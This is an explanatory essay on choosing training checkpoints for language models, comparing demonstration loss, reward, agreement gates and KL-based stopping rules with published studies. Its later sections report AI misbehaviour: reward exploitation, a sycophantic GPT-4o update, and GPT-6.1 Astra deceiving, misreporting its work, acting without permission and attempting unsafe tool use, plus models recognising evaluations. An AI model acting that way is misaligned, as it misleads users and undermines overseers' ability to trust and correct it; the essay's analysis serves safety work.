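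Loss can also rise while the answers stay equally good. Suppose half of the reference answers to a type of question open with the conclusion and half with the reasons, and both openings are fine. An early checkpoint gives each opening a 50% chance, so its average loss on the choice of opening is 0.69. A later checkpoint gives the conclusion a 98% chance, which raises that loss to 1.97. A reader who sees one answer from each checkpoint would notice no decline in quality.

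### Why InstructGPT's developers did not select by loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. The researchers first trained the model to imitate answers to about 12,700 prompts, most of them written by hired labellers, for 16 epochs, or passes through the data. Validation loss was lowest after one epoch, but further training improved both reward model scores and human ratings.

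They therefore chose their final supervised models by reward-model score on held-out prompts, having found that this score predicted human preferences better than validation loss did. They trained the 6-billion-parameter reward model on labellers' rankings of four to nine answers per prompt. In a test with several such models, each predicted the preferences of labellers outside its training data 69.6% of the time. The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

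The reward model's score was a reasonable guide here because the candidates had only imitated demonstrations, so none had learned to exploit the reward model. The score is less reliable for choosing among checkpoints after reinforcement learning, as Gao and colleagues' curves show.

The team still used loss to set the learning rates for the supervised models that served as starting points for reinforcement learning. They looked for low loss on both the held-out demonstrations and the general text mixed into training, which lasted only two epochs. These models were also the reference for the KL penalty, so later training had to stay near a policy that the researchers had chosen partly for its agreement with demonstrations.

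### Repeated training on the same demonstrations

Later work has found the same pattern in agents, which are language models that take actions such as searching. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) reports on 11 runs that trained agents to imitate a teacher model's demonstrations, and measured validation loss on 818 held-out tasks. In 10 of the runs, loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the checkpoint that solved the most development tasks always came from the third epoch or later. Selecting by loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points, with a median of 3.9. Luck probably inflates this gap a little, because the best checkpoint was chosen and scored on the same development tasks.

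O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of the extra epochs. They trained Qwen and Llama models with about 8 billion parameters on four business tasks, with 5,000 examples per task. They did separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. For each task, a language model graded the answers by criteria developed with the customer.

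Validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every case and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. The judged score on the task held steady or improved up to eight epochs. But scores on IFEval, a test of whether a model follows general instructions, fell in about half the cases. The IFEval score of one Qwen model trained on customer support dropped from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight.

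A developer who stopped at the lowest loss would have kept more of the general ability, but partly by coincidence, because the held-out demonstrations covered only the customer's task and gave no direct evidence about other instructions. The trained models also scored 0.05 to 0.44 lower than the untrained ones on the judges' scales for the other three business tasks. Developers who care about these other abilities could add demonstrations of them to the selection set or test them separately.

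Loss worked better for comparing learning rates and batch sizes. The researchers scored 220 models, holding the base model, task and training method fixed within each comparison. Models with lower loss tended to have higher judged scores, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88. These models had seen each example only once, so their losses probably depended more on how well they had learned the task than on how strongly they favoured one wording. Some learning rates were also bad enough to both raise the loss and worsen the answers, which makes the models easier to rank than neighbouring checkpoints.

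Demonstration loss did not reliably rank models from different families by judged quality. Before any fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but got lower scores from the judges. Cowling found a similar reversal between different kinds of robot policy.

A model drafted each training example in this study and revised it until it met the customer's criteria. The judges scored the trained models on the same criteria, so copying the examples and satisfying the judges were nearly the same goal. These conditions were unusually favourable to choosing checkpoints by loss, yet the lowest loss did not identify the epoch with the highest judged score.

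Whether accuracy peaks before or after the lowest loss also depends on the training data. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) examines pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. In single-language runs, accuracy peaked after the lowest-loss checkpoint 84% of the time, and the average gap in accuracy was about 2%. In runs that mixed Arabic and English, accuracy peaked at or before the lowest loss 87% of the time, with a gap of 0.6%. Training past the lowest loss is therefore no safer as a general rule than stopping there.

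### Copying the style without the content

The clearest failure of demonstration loss is in research planning, where a plan can sound right and still omit what the task requires. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, with ten criteria and a reference plan for each goal. Another model, Claude-4-Sonnet, then checked new plans against the criteria. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also followed all seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and justifying each choice.

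The researchers trained Qwen-3-4B on the reference plans with several settings and selected the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. In other runs they used reinforcement learning, with a larger Qwen model grading each plan.

| Source of the plans | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|
| Reference plans | 24.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B before this training | 12.0% |
| Imitation of the reference plans, lowest loss | 3.4% |
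| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty | 29.7% |

The imitating model learned superficial features of the reference plans, such as their first word, but began to miss requirements stated explicitly in the research goal. The reference plans were vague and left out important details, but they satisfied twice as many criteria as the original model's plans, so a model that had learned their content should have improved.

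The comparison includes only the lowest-loss checkpoint, so the drop to 3.4% may come from the training rather than the choice of checkpoint. Every other checkpoint might have been as bad. But a developer who looked only at loss would not have known that the selected model was worse than the starting model. Judging the starting model and every checkpoint on content would have revealed this.

The last two rows resemble Case B of the invented run, because the KL penalty lowered the score by 6.4 points. Goel and colleagues read samples of the plans written without the penalty and noticed no exploitation of the reward.

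Their main run, with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, did show signs of over-optimisation. A frozen copy of the model graded the plans during training, and its scores kept rising, but scores from the stronger Claude grader stopped rising after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The researchers chose the checkpoint at step 100, using a separate judge of quality instead of training reward or agreement with the reference plans.

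Human experts then compared the step-100 checkpoint's plans with the original model's for 100 research goals. They preferred the checkpoint's plans in 70% of judgements, but found them less feasible and slightly less clear to carry out. The experts did not compare this checkpoint with later ones, so their ratings are evidence that training helped, but not that step 100 was the best place to stop.

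### When a wide spread of answers is the goal

Demonstration loss gave better results in a study where the developers wanted varied solutions. When a program can test solutions automatically, a model may make many attempts at a coding problem and needs only one to pass. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for this setting. They had the model write five solutions to each problem, showing it the earlier ones and asking for something different each time, and then trained it to produce each solution from the problem alone.

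Their main measure was pass@100, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts passes the tests. They held out a tenth of the problems and kept the epoch with the lowest loss on them. This was the second epoch for HumanEval+ and the first for MBPP+, which are both sets of short programming problems. To check this rule, they also measured pass@100 after other epochs.

| Epoch | Validation loss, HumanEval+ | Pass@100, HumanEval+ | Pass@100, MBPP+ |
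|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.409 | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| 2 | 0.389 | 96.3% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 0.444 | 95.5% | 87.2% |

The lowest-loss epoch was the best, or tied for best, on both sets, but the differences were tiny. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so the second epoch's lead over the first is about one problem. On MBPP+, the second epoch beat the third by 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.4. Selecting by loss did no harm here, but there is only slight evidence that it helped.

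Loss suits this goal because it heavily penalises a model for almost never producing a particular demonstrated solution. Suppose the usual approach to a problem always fails and a rarer one always works. A model that tries the rarer approach 5% of the time has only a 5% chance of succeeding on one attempt, but a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. A model that has stopped trying it never succeeds. In the earlier example, settling on one opening raised the loss without making any single answer worse, but settling on one approach to a coding problem can reduce the chance of solving it in 100 attempts.

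The same training made single attempts less likely to succeed. On HumanEval+, Fithian and colleagues found that pass@100 rose from the original model's 85.1% to 96.0%, while single-attempt success fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. On DS-1000, a set of data-science problems, pass@100 rose from 50.7% to 63.2% and single-attempt success fell from 35.7% to 29.3%. Whether the trained model is better therefore depends on how many attempts its users can check.

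The demonstrations in this study were the model's own solutions, including the incorrect ones. Low loss therefore meant that a checkpoint reproduced a varied set of attempts, not that it agreed with a trusted source. By contrast, in Chang and colleagues' main analysis, selecting checkpoints by loss did worse than keeping the last one.

### Scoring checkpoints by reward on hard questions

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can refine the reward instead of using reference texts. Nguyen and colleagues propose uncertainty-guided checkpoint selection, which picks checkpoints by their reward on the questions the policy finds hardest. Overall reward includes many easy questions that most checkpoints answer correctly, so it may hide differences on the hard ones.

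The method scores each checkpoint from the training log in four steps:

1. Take the questions from the last 100 training steps before the checkpoint. With eight questions per step, this gives 800, each with eight answers from the policy.
2. For each answer, calculate the policy's average negative log-likelihood per token. A high value means that the policy was unsure of what it wrote.
3. Average this over the eight answers and keep the questions with the highest values, for example the top 3%, or 24 questions.
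4. Average the reward over the answers to those questions.

This method uses the same likelihood formula as demonstration loss but applies it to the policy's own answers, so it measures confidence rather than agreement. Suppose one checkpoint has an overall reward of 0.80 and a reward of 0.20 on the questions it is least confident about, and another has 0.78 and 0.35. Selection by training reward would choose the first checkpoint, while this method would choose the second.

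The experiments covered three models, three training sets and four benchmarks, for 36 combinations. The method was best or tied for best in 20 of them. The table gives accuracy averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, calculated from the published results.

| Selection rule | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on uncertain questions | 39.1% | 6.7% | 10.5% | 23.1% |
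| Highest training reward | 38.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| Highest reward on validation questions | 38.2% | 6.3% | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Last checkpoint | 37.6% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 20.4% |

Most of the gain over the last checkpoint comes from MATH-500 and AMC 2023, but both results need some caution. The researchers used MATH-500 to choose what percentage of questions to keep for each model and training set, so those scores partly reflect tuning. AMC 2023 has only 50 problems, and accuracy on it often varied by several points between runs. The average gain on the other two benchmarks was about 0.2 points.

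The method assumes that the reward is accurate on hard questions. This is plausible when the reward comes from checking a final answer in mathematics. It is riskier when the policy can earn reward without doing the task, because a shortcut can raise reward most on questions the policy can't solve. If the policy becomes confident in the shortcut, those questions may also drop out of the uncertain group.

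Moya and colleagues' impossibility result also applies here, because the score depends only on the training record. The method can help find a checkpoint that earns its reward more consistently, but it can't show whether the policy deserves that reward.

### Matching an agent's decisions instead of its wording

When a model takes actions, developers can compare its decisions with the trusted reference's instead of comparing tokens. Suppose a customer with two open orders writes "cancel my order", and a trusted employee asks which one. A checkpoint that asks the same question in different words has made the same decision. Another checkpoint might copy the employee's friendly opening and then cancel the newer order. This second checkpoint could have the lower token loss if the opening makes up most of the reference answer.

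Let d(y) be the decision in a reply y, such as refusing, asking a question, or calling a particular tool with particular inputs. If the reference's decision is d*, the probability that a checkpoint makes it is

P(d* | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over all replies y for which d(y) = d*.

The probability that a model makes the reference's decision includes every wording of that decision. Developers can't list all the wordings, but they can estimate the probability by sampling, for example, 20 replies and counting how many make the same decision as the reference. Sampling takes more compute than calculating token loss, and someone must write rules or use another model to classify the replies.

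Tool calls are the easiest decisions to classify because they have a fixed format. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026), a benchmark for long-running assistants, applies explicit rules to the first message in which an assistant calls the required tool. Some tests check only that it chose the right tool, while others also check the inputs. If the assistant calls that tool several times in one message, every call must have the right inputs, so an assistant that cancels two orders fails if it should have cancelled only one. List inputs match if they contain the same items in any order.

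For phone agents, *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* similarly reports both whether an agent chose the right type of action, such as a tap, and whether the whole action matched. These measures can distinguish checkpoints that often choose the right type but the wrong target from those that choose the wrong type.

The action that takes place sometimes differs from the text a model writes. In the household game ALFWorld, for example, the program that collects data replaces an invalid command with a similar valid one. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the replacement as the action because that is the command that changes the game. Developers who compare decisions should put each checkpoint's output through the same repair step before scoring it.

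Decision matching still penalises a valid alternative route. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) therefore has a language model read two complete attempts at a task and decide whether they reached the same outcome. This measures how consistent an agent is with itself. Replacing one attempt with a trusted demonstration would measure the agent's agreement with the demonstration instead. However, developers would have to run every checkpoint through whole tasks, and an error by the judging model could hide a harmful difference.

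Even successful demonstrations contain steps that a good agent doesn't need to copy. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) includes a benchmark of 3,000 decisions from high-scoring attempts at search, terminal and software tasks. Language models labelled each decision as critical, exploratory or noisy. Developers could count only the critical decisions in a selection set, as Huang and colleagues' robot measure counts only critical intervals, but they would first need to check a sample of the labels by hand.

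An overall match rate can also hide errors on rare but important decisions. If the trusted reference refuses 5 requests out of 100, a checkpoint that never refuses can still match 95% of its decisions. Another checkpoint with the same match rate might differ only in asking five unnecessary questions. A developer should therefore report agreement separately for requests that the reference refused, asked about and acted on, and collect enough examples of each.

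Some developers already train on individual decisions. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) describes training a policy to prefer each expert action over an alternative sampled from the policy in the same situation. A similar comparison on held-out situations could rank checkpoints by how often they prefer the expert's action. However, the sampled alternative may also be correct, and a high score would be weaker evidence for checkpoints trained this way.

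None of these 2026 works appears to test whether agreement on decisions picks better checkpoints than token loss does. The 11 agent runs in *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* would allow a simple test, since they already have saved checkpoints, teacher demonstrations and measured success rates. Researchers could score each checkpoint by its agreement with the teacher's decisions on the 818 held-out tasks, then see whether the score peaks at the first epoch, where loss was usually lowest, or later, where the agents solved more tasks.

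## Combining an agreement gate with reward

Each checkpoint has an agreement score and a training reward, whether developers measure agreement by tokens, decisions or distances. Developers can use both numbers in a gate, add them together, or use agreement to decide which checkpoints should get more expensive tests. In Case A of the invented run, where the policy exploits its reward after step 600, these methods can lead to different choices.

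### Gates, weighted sums and shortlists

A weighted sum gives each checkpoint the score R + wA, where R is its reward, A is its agreement, and w is a weight the developers choose. The table applies several rules to Case A. The last two rows assume that the full test measures true quality exactly.

| Rule | Step chosen | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gate at 0.70, then highest reward | 600 | 0.66 |
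| Reward plus agreement | 600 | 0.66 |
| Reward plus half of agreement | 800 | 0.45 |
| Full test of the three checkpoints with highest agreement | 400 | 0.61 |
| Full test of the four checkpoints with highest agreement | 600 | 0.66 |

The weight w sets how much reward a unit of agreement is worth. Between steps 600 and 800, reward rises by 0.11 and agreement falls by 0.18, so step 800 scores higher than step 600 whenever w is below 0.11/0.18, or 0.61. Below 0.47, the sum picks step 1000, the worst policy in the run. Weights between 0.61 and 2.67 pick step 600, and higher ones pick earlier checkpoints. The gate also has some room for error, since any pass mark above 0.58 and up to 0.76 picks step 600.

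A pass mark is easier to choose than a weight because agreement has a fixed scale and reward often doesn't. If the developers doubled every reward, the order of the checkpoints by reward would stay the same and so would the gate's choice, but reward plus agreement would now pick step 800.

A sum also lets a high enough reward make up for any loss of agreement. A later checkpoint with a reward of 1.20 and an agreement of 0.35 would have a sum of 1.55, beating step 600's 1.50, but the gate would still reject it. Exploitation is one of the main causes of unusually high reward, so the sum protects least against the most successful exploitation.

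The gate ignores differences in agreement except at the pass mark. It rejects a checkpoint with an agreement of 0.69 but accepts one with 0.71, and it ranks a checkpoint with a reward of 0.74 and an agreement of 0.71 above one with a reward of 0.73 and an agreement of 0.81. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem is closer to a weighted sum, because it reduces the gain in reward by a penalty for distance. The size of that penalty depends on the correlation between the training reward and the true reward, so a developer who hasn't estimated the correlation can only guess at the weight.

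Only the shortlist can find the best checkpoint in both Case A and Case B, because the full test adds information that reward and agreement lack. But a shortlist of the four checkpoints with the highest agreement would leave out step 1000, the best policy in Case B. A better shortlist would be step 600, which the gate selects, and step 1000, which has the highest reward. If each policy makes 20 attempts and succeeds at a rate equal to its true quality, the better one wins at least about 95% of the time in both cases.

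This works only if the full test doesn't share the reward's flaw. The developers should also run that test in an isolated environment, because one of the two policies may have learned to do harm.

### Sampling error near the pass mark

Step 600 passes the gate with a score of 0.76 on 100 decisions, but its true agreement could be below 0.70. A cautious developer can require a lower confidence bound to reach the pass mark instead of the score itself. For a score Â from n independent decisions, a simple one-sided 95% bound is

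Â − 1.645 · √[Â(1 − Â) / n].

The bound is 0.69 for step 600, which narrowly fails, and 0.72 for step 400, which scored 0.79 and passes. The cautious gate therefore selects step 400, whose true quality is 0.61, compared with 0.66 for step 600.

With 100 decisions, the cautious gate requires a score of at least 0.77. A checkpoint with a true agreement of 0.65 passes it less than 1% of the time, compared with about 17% for the simple gate. But a checkpoint with a true agreement of 0.76, which should pass, passes the cautious gate only about 45% of the time, compared with 93% for the simple gate. Which gate is better depends on whether releasing a bad checkpoint is worse than discarding a good one.

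Developers can also treat checkpoints near the pass mark as undecided. Steps 0, 200 and 400 clearly pass, and steps 800 and 1000 clearly fail, since even the upper bound for step 800 is only 0.66. Only step 600 needs more data, and it would pass if it still scored 0.76 over 200 decisions. Developers should fix the size of the larger sample in advance, because adding decisions until the lower bound exceeds the pass mark will let through too many bad checkpoints.

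These bounds apply to one checkpoint at a time, and a guarantee over all six needs more data, as calculated earlier. The bounds also assume independent decisions, so a robotics team would need about 100 trajectories rather than 100 video frames.

A comparison with the starting policy can be more precise. The clone at step 0 scored 0.82, so a pass mark of 0.70 allows a drop of 0.12. Suppose step 600 and the clone differ on ten decisions, and the clone matches the reference on eight of them while step 600 matches it on the other two. The drop is 0.06, with an upper 95% bound of about 0.11. This is within the limit, so step 600 would pass this version of the gate without any more demonstrations. However, a poor starting policy lowers the standard for every later checkpoint.

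### Where to set the pass mark

One guide for setting the pass mark is how often trusted demonstrators agree with one another. Suppose five operators each handle the same 200 situations, and each operator's average match rate with the other four ranges from 72% to 80%. A pass mark of 78% would reject some of these trusted operators, while 70% would accept them all.

A policy can match the demonstrators more often than they match each other without being better than they are. This is because always taking the most common action gives a higher match rate than varying as people do, as in the earlier chess example. The match rate among demonstrators is therefore a standard a policy can reach and exceed.

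Routine decisions can make the standard meaningless. If each demonstrator independently chooses "continue" 90% of the time, two demonstrators agree about 82% of the time, while a policy that always continues agrees with them 90% of the time. Before setting a pass mark, developers should check what such a trivial policy would score. If the policy would pass, they need separate pass marks for routine and consequential decisions.

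This method requires several people to act in the same situations, which most recordings don't provide. Developers could instead use an earlier run in which an independent evaluation found where quality began to fall, and set the mark between the agreement scores of the good and bad checkpoints. But that mark may not suit a new reward. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the distance at which quality peaked changed with the size of the reward model.

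Agreement among demonstrators also doesn't show how far a better policy would depart from them, which depends on how likely the run is to improve on its reference. In the invented run, lowering the mark from 0.70 to 0.50 improves the average result only if the chance of Case A is below 40%.

### Reading the disagreements

A match rate counts every disagreement equally. Suppose two checkpoints of a coding agent each match a trusted engineer on 99 of 100 decisions. On the remaining decision, the engineer ran the tests and reported that a repair worked. The first checkpoint reported success without running the tests. The second ran them, found that they missed a case, and added a test for it before reporting. Both score 0.99, even though the first made an unsupported claim and the second did better work than the engineer.

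Someone therefore needs to read the disagreements. The reader can compare the two actions for each situation in random order, without knowing which came from the demonstrator, and judge whether one is better or both are acceptable. In the invented run, the step 1000 checkpoint differs from the reference on 59 decisions. If the reader examines 20 of these at random and finds the policy's action worse in 15, that is strong evidence for Case A. If harmful and helpful departures were equally common, a result at least that bad would occur about 2% of the time.

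The most useful disagreements are those that appeared during reinforcement learning, because they show what training on the reward changed. The clone matched the reference on 82 decisions and step 1000 matched it on 41, so at least 41 disagreements appeared during this training. Many of the others may be harmless habits that the clone already had.

Developers can also decide in advance to reject a checkpoint for one severe departure, such as deleting a user's files, whatever its score. Finding none in 100 independent decisions is limited reassurance, since a policy that makes such a mistake 3% of the time would still make none in about one in 20 samples of that size. People reading the decisions may also prefer an action that only sounds competent, and they can't see what would have happened next. If developers change the training based on what they read, they also need new demonstrations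 for the next gate.

### When training already limits departure

Passing an agreement gate is weaker evidence if training already included a KL penalty towards the same reference. The invented example below shows how much weaker it can be.

Suppose half of all checkpoints exploit their reward. Without a penalty, 95% of healthy checkpoints and 30% of exploiting ones pass the gate, so a checkpoint that passes has a 76% chance of being healthy. With a penalty, suppose the pass rates rise to 98% and 85%, because exploiting checkpoints now stay close to the reference too. A checkpoint that passes then has only a 54% chance of being healthy, so passing adds little evidence. Failing is still informative, because 88% of the checkpoints that fail are exploiting ones. These figures don't justify removing the penalty, since it may also have made exploitation less common.

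A gate adds more if it measures something the penalty leaves out. It could use held-out human demonstrations instead of the reference model, compare decisions instead of tokens, or measure the largest departure instead of the average. In some settings developers could drop the penalty and rely on selection, since Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty gave no better quality at a given distance than stopping early.

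An agreement gate can't use demonstrations the policy was trained on, because the policy can memorise them and still behave differently elsewhere. This is a particular risk when training keeps mixing the demonstrations into reinforcement learning, because every update trains the policy to match them again, even if the reward is changing its behaviour in other situations.

If developers retrain until a run passes the gate, they are optimising for the gate rather than only selecting with it, and a lucky pass also becomes more likely. Suppose a training method always produces a policy that exploits its reward, but 10% of its runs pass the gate by luck. The chance of at least one pass is 41% after five runs and 65% after ten. The risk grows faster if the developers respond to each failure by adding demonstrations similar to the ones the policy missed, because each new run is then more likely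 to pass even if the policy still exploits the reward. Developers should count the failed runs, set a limit on them, and look for the cause of a failure in the reward before they train again.

### Stopping runs when KL rises too fast

Some developers already use divergence from a reference to discard runs. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a method for finding good training settings, such as the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty. It tries many settings on a small model with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, then trains the full-sized model with the best ones. It abandons a trial if any of these happens for five training steps in a row:

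- KL divergence from the reference model rises by more than 15% at each step.
- Training reward falls by more than 10% at each step.
- Training reward stays at zero.

The KL rule limits only how fast the divergence grows. It triggers only if the divergence roughly doubles in five steps (1.15⁵ = 2.01). A run whose divergence grew by 14% at every step would never trigger it, although after 50 steps the divergence would be about 700 times as large. An agreement gate with a fixed pass mark would eventually reject such a run. But the KL rule can act within a few steps, before the developers have saved a checkpoint.

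Chen and colleagues use the rule to avoid unstable training rather than to detect exploitation. They tested the whole method on grade-school mathematics problems with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 48-hour search limit. The final model answered 88.17% of the problems correctly, compared with 86.35% when they removed all the stopping rules. Because they removed the rules together, we can't tell how much of the difference came from the KL rule. Some of it probably came from abandoning poor trials early, which left more time for others. We also can't tell how many abandoned trials would have recovered, because the method doesn't evaluate them.

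They also found that varying the strength of the KL penalty between 0.0005 and 0.005 made little difference to a small model's accuracy, unlike changes to most of the other settings. If penalties this weak barely restrict the policy, its checkpoints may still differ enough in agreement for a later gate to separate them. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't compare checkpoints with held-out demonstrations.

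### Two release decisions at OpenAI

Companies face a similar choice when they decide whether to release a model that scores well on some measures but worries its testers. Two such decisions at OpenAI had opposite outcomes. They show how developers weigh favourable scores against other evidence, though neither tested agreement with demonstrations.

The first is an update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together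 weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the new version because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It changed the model's instructions two days after the release and began restoring the previous version the day after that.

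The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI says the measures it uses in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of rating to the training reward. A model that learns to please users will tend to do well on both the trial and the reward. The testers' judgement was more independent of the reward, but OpenAI gave it less weight than the favourable numbers. A weighted sum similarly lets a high reward make up for low agreement. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good, which is closer to a gate.

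Comparing the model's responses with demonstrations might have exposed the change, but only with suitable examples. Ordinary factual questions probably wouldn't have revealed it. OpenAI says that before reinforcement learning, it trains its models on ideal responses written by people or existing models. A developer could hold back some of these responses, especially replies to users who want approval for a rash plan, and check whether each new version still questions the plan.

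The second decision concerned GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story from 28 September 2026, gives details from OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, and others, as reported by the Wall Street Journal. The model did not do well enough in OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately reported what it had or had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

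According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had improved in other ways, such as being less likely to give up when a task became hard, but these gains were not enough. This resembles a gate, because the improvement did not make up for missing the required standard. OpenAI also uses gates earlier in development. For the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, it describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

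These gates seem to measure specific kinds of misconduct rather than agreement. The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has headings for obeying restrictions, avoiding deception and behaving well in realistic work environments, but none for a comparison with held-out demonstrations. Such tests avoid a flaw of agreement gates, which can penalise a model for finding a better way to do a task. But they catch only the kinds of misconduct a company tests for before release, and in April 2025 OpenAI's release tests did not yet cover sycophancy.

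Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI set the right standard for GPT-6.1 Astra, because they don't know what the model would have done after release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Honest reporting was one of the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so the standard evidently allowed some decline there.

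The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was under evaluation. A policy that behaves better during tests can pass a gate it should fail, including an agreement gate if the policy can tell the held-out situations from real work. Developers can make the two harder to tell apart by drawing the held-out situations from ordinary use.
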